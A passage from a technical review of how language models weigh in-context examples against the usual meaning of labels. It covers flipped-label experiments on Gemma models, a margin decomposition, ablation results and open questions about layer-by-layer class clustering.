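| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 13.0% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 9.9% | 27.0% | 37.0% | 93.1% |

A rule that treats labels as arbitrary symbols would give about the same values in the last two columns. The values are far apart for every model, so such a rule can't fully explain these predictions. However, every model followed the flipped labels more often with eight examples than with one. The models therefore seem to use both the examples and the labels' usual meanings, though the balance differs greatly between models.

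The test also involves more than the meaning of the labels, because each prompt begins with an instruction to classify reviews as POS or NEG, which contradicts the flipped examples. This may partly explain why, on film reviews, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B resisted the flipped labels more than the base version did. Krishna Kumar used at most eight examples, and the rates were still rising at eight. As the paper notes, Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that much larger models can learn flipped labels.

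Gao and Gao measured the same conflict without relying on a yes-or-no count. They used label words such as "animal" and "food" in their usual roles and then exchanged them. Let $R$ be the part of the margin that follows the examples and $P$ the part that follows the words' meanings. The margin in favour of the label that the examples indicate is then

$$M_{\text{usual}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P .$$

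In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, $R$ was about 2.7 to 2.9 nats and $P$ about 2.2 to 2.7. The two nearly cancelled when the labels were swapped, which is consistent with the mixed behaviour in the table. Any two margins can be split this way, so the equations alone don't show that the model adds two separate signals.

Gao and Gao's interventions provide better evidence for separate signals. Removing the MLPs outside the circuit lowered the margin by 3.8 nats when the labels were meaningful words, but by only 1.1 nats when they were arbitrary. The labels' meaning therefore seems to affect the answer largely through parts of the model that the simplified averaging networks don't have.

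One could add prior meaning to the coupled update by giving the query a small initial lead for one label, but this would also shift attention toward examples with that label. With $\gamma = 5$ and two classes, a lead of 0.2 for POS multiplies the relative weight of examples labelled POS by $e^{5 \times 0.2} \approx 2.7$. In a prompt with flipped labels, those examples are negative reviews. If label meaning instead only adds to the final scores, attention should not change. Comparing attention weights for meaningful and arbitrary labels would help distinguish the two possibilities.

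### Do the examples of a class draw together?

The query's gradual separation and alignment are well documented, but both can happen without repeated averaging. Lutz and colleagues prove that the context examples separate by class under certain conditions, but there is no comparable layer-by-layer measurement of those examples. Yang and colleagues recorded only the query.

Gao and Gao's experiments suggest that same-class examples would become more alike even without averaging over one another. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that write a class direction into each label token read the class from the sentence just before the label, not from other examples. Every label token that follows a complaint therefore gains a similar component. The heads write the same direction whichever label follows the sentence, so this step does not depend on whether the labels agree.

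Class information seems to work best when it builds up gradually across layers. In SmolLM3-3B, Gao and Gao added the class direction to label tokens by hand, in prompts where the model had not linked the classes to the labels on its own. Adding it at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while spreading the same amount over four layers raised it by 0.56. With twice the amount, the gains were 0.20 for one layer and 0.69 for four. Repeated averaging could explain this, but Gao and Gao suggest that each layer uses and transforms what earlier layers have added, which doesn't require any averaging between examples.

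It is also unclear whether the query moves towards its class in the way the coupled update describes. In that update, the feature part of the score is a multiple of the ordinary inner product, so matching tokens must point in similar directions. In Qwen3-4B, the direction representing the query's class has a cosine of only 0.07 with the class direction in the label tokens. Later heads can still match the two because their query and key matrices translate between them. About 64% of the squared length of the query's class signal lies in the space these heads use for matching, compared with 4% for a random space of the same size. The distance between the query and the examples may therefore be a poor guide to which examples the model treats as similar.

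No one appears to have fitted the coupled update, or any other complete layer-by-layer rule, to a language model. The closest attempt is Gao and Gao's softmax formula, but it covers only the attention weights, not how the tokens change afterwards.

A more direct test would compare the spread of the label tokens within each class with the distance between classes at every layer. Repeating the measurement without attention between examples, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, would show how much of the clustering depends on averaging. Researchers could then give a few examples the wrong label. If label agreement drives the clustering, those examples should move towards the class of their new label.
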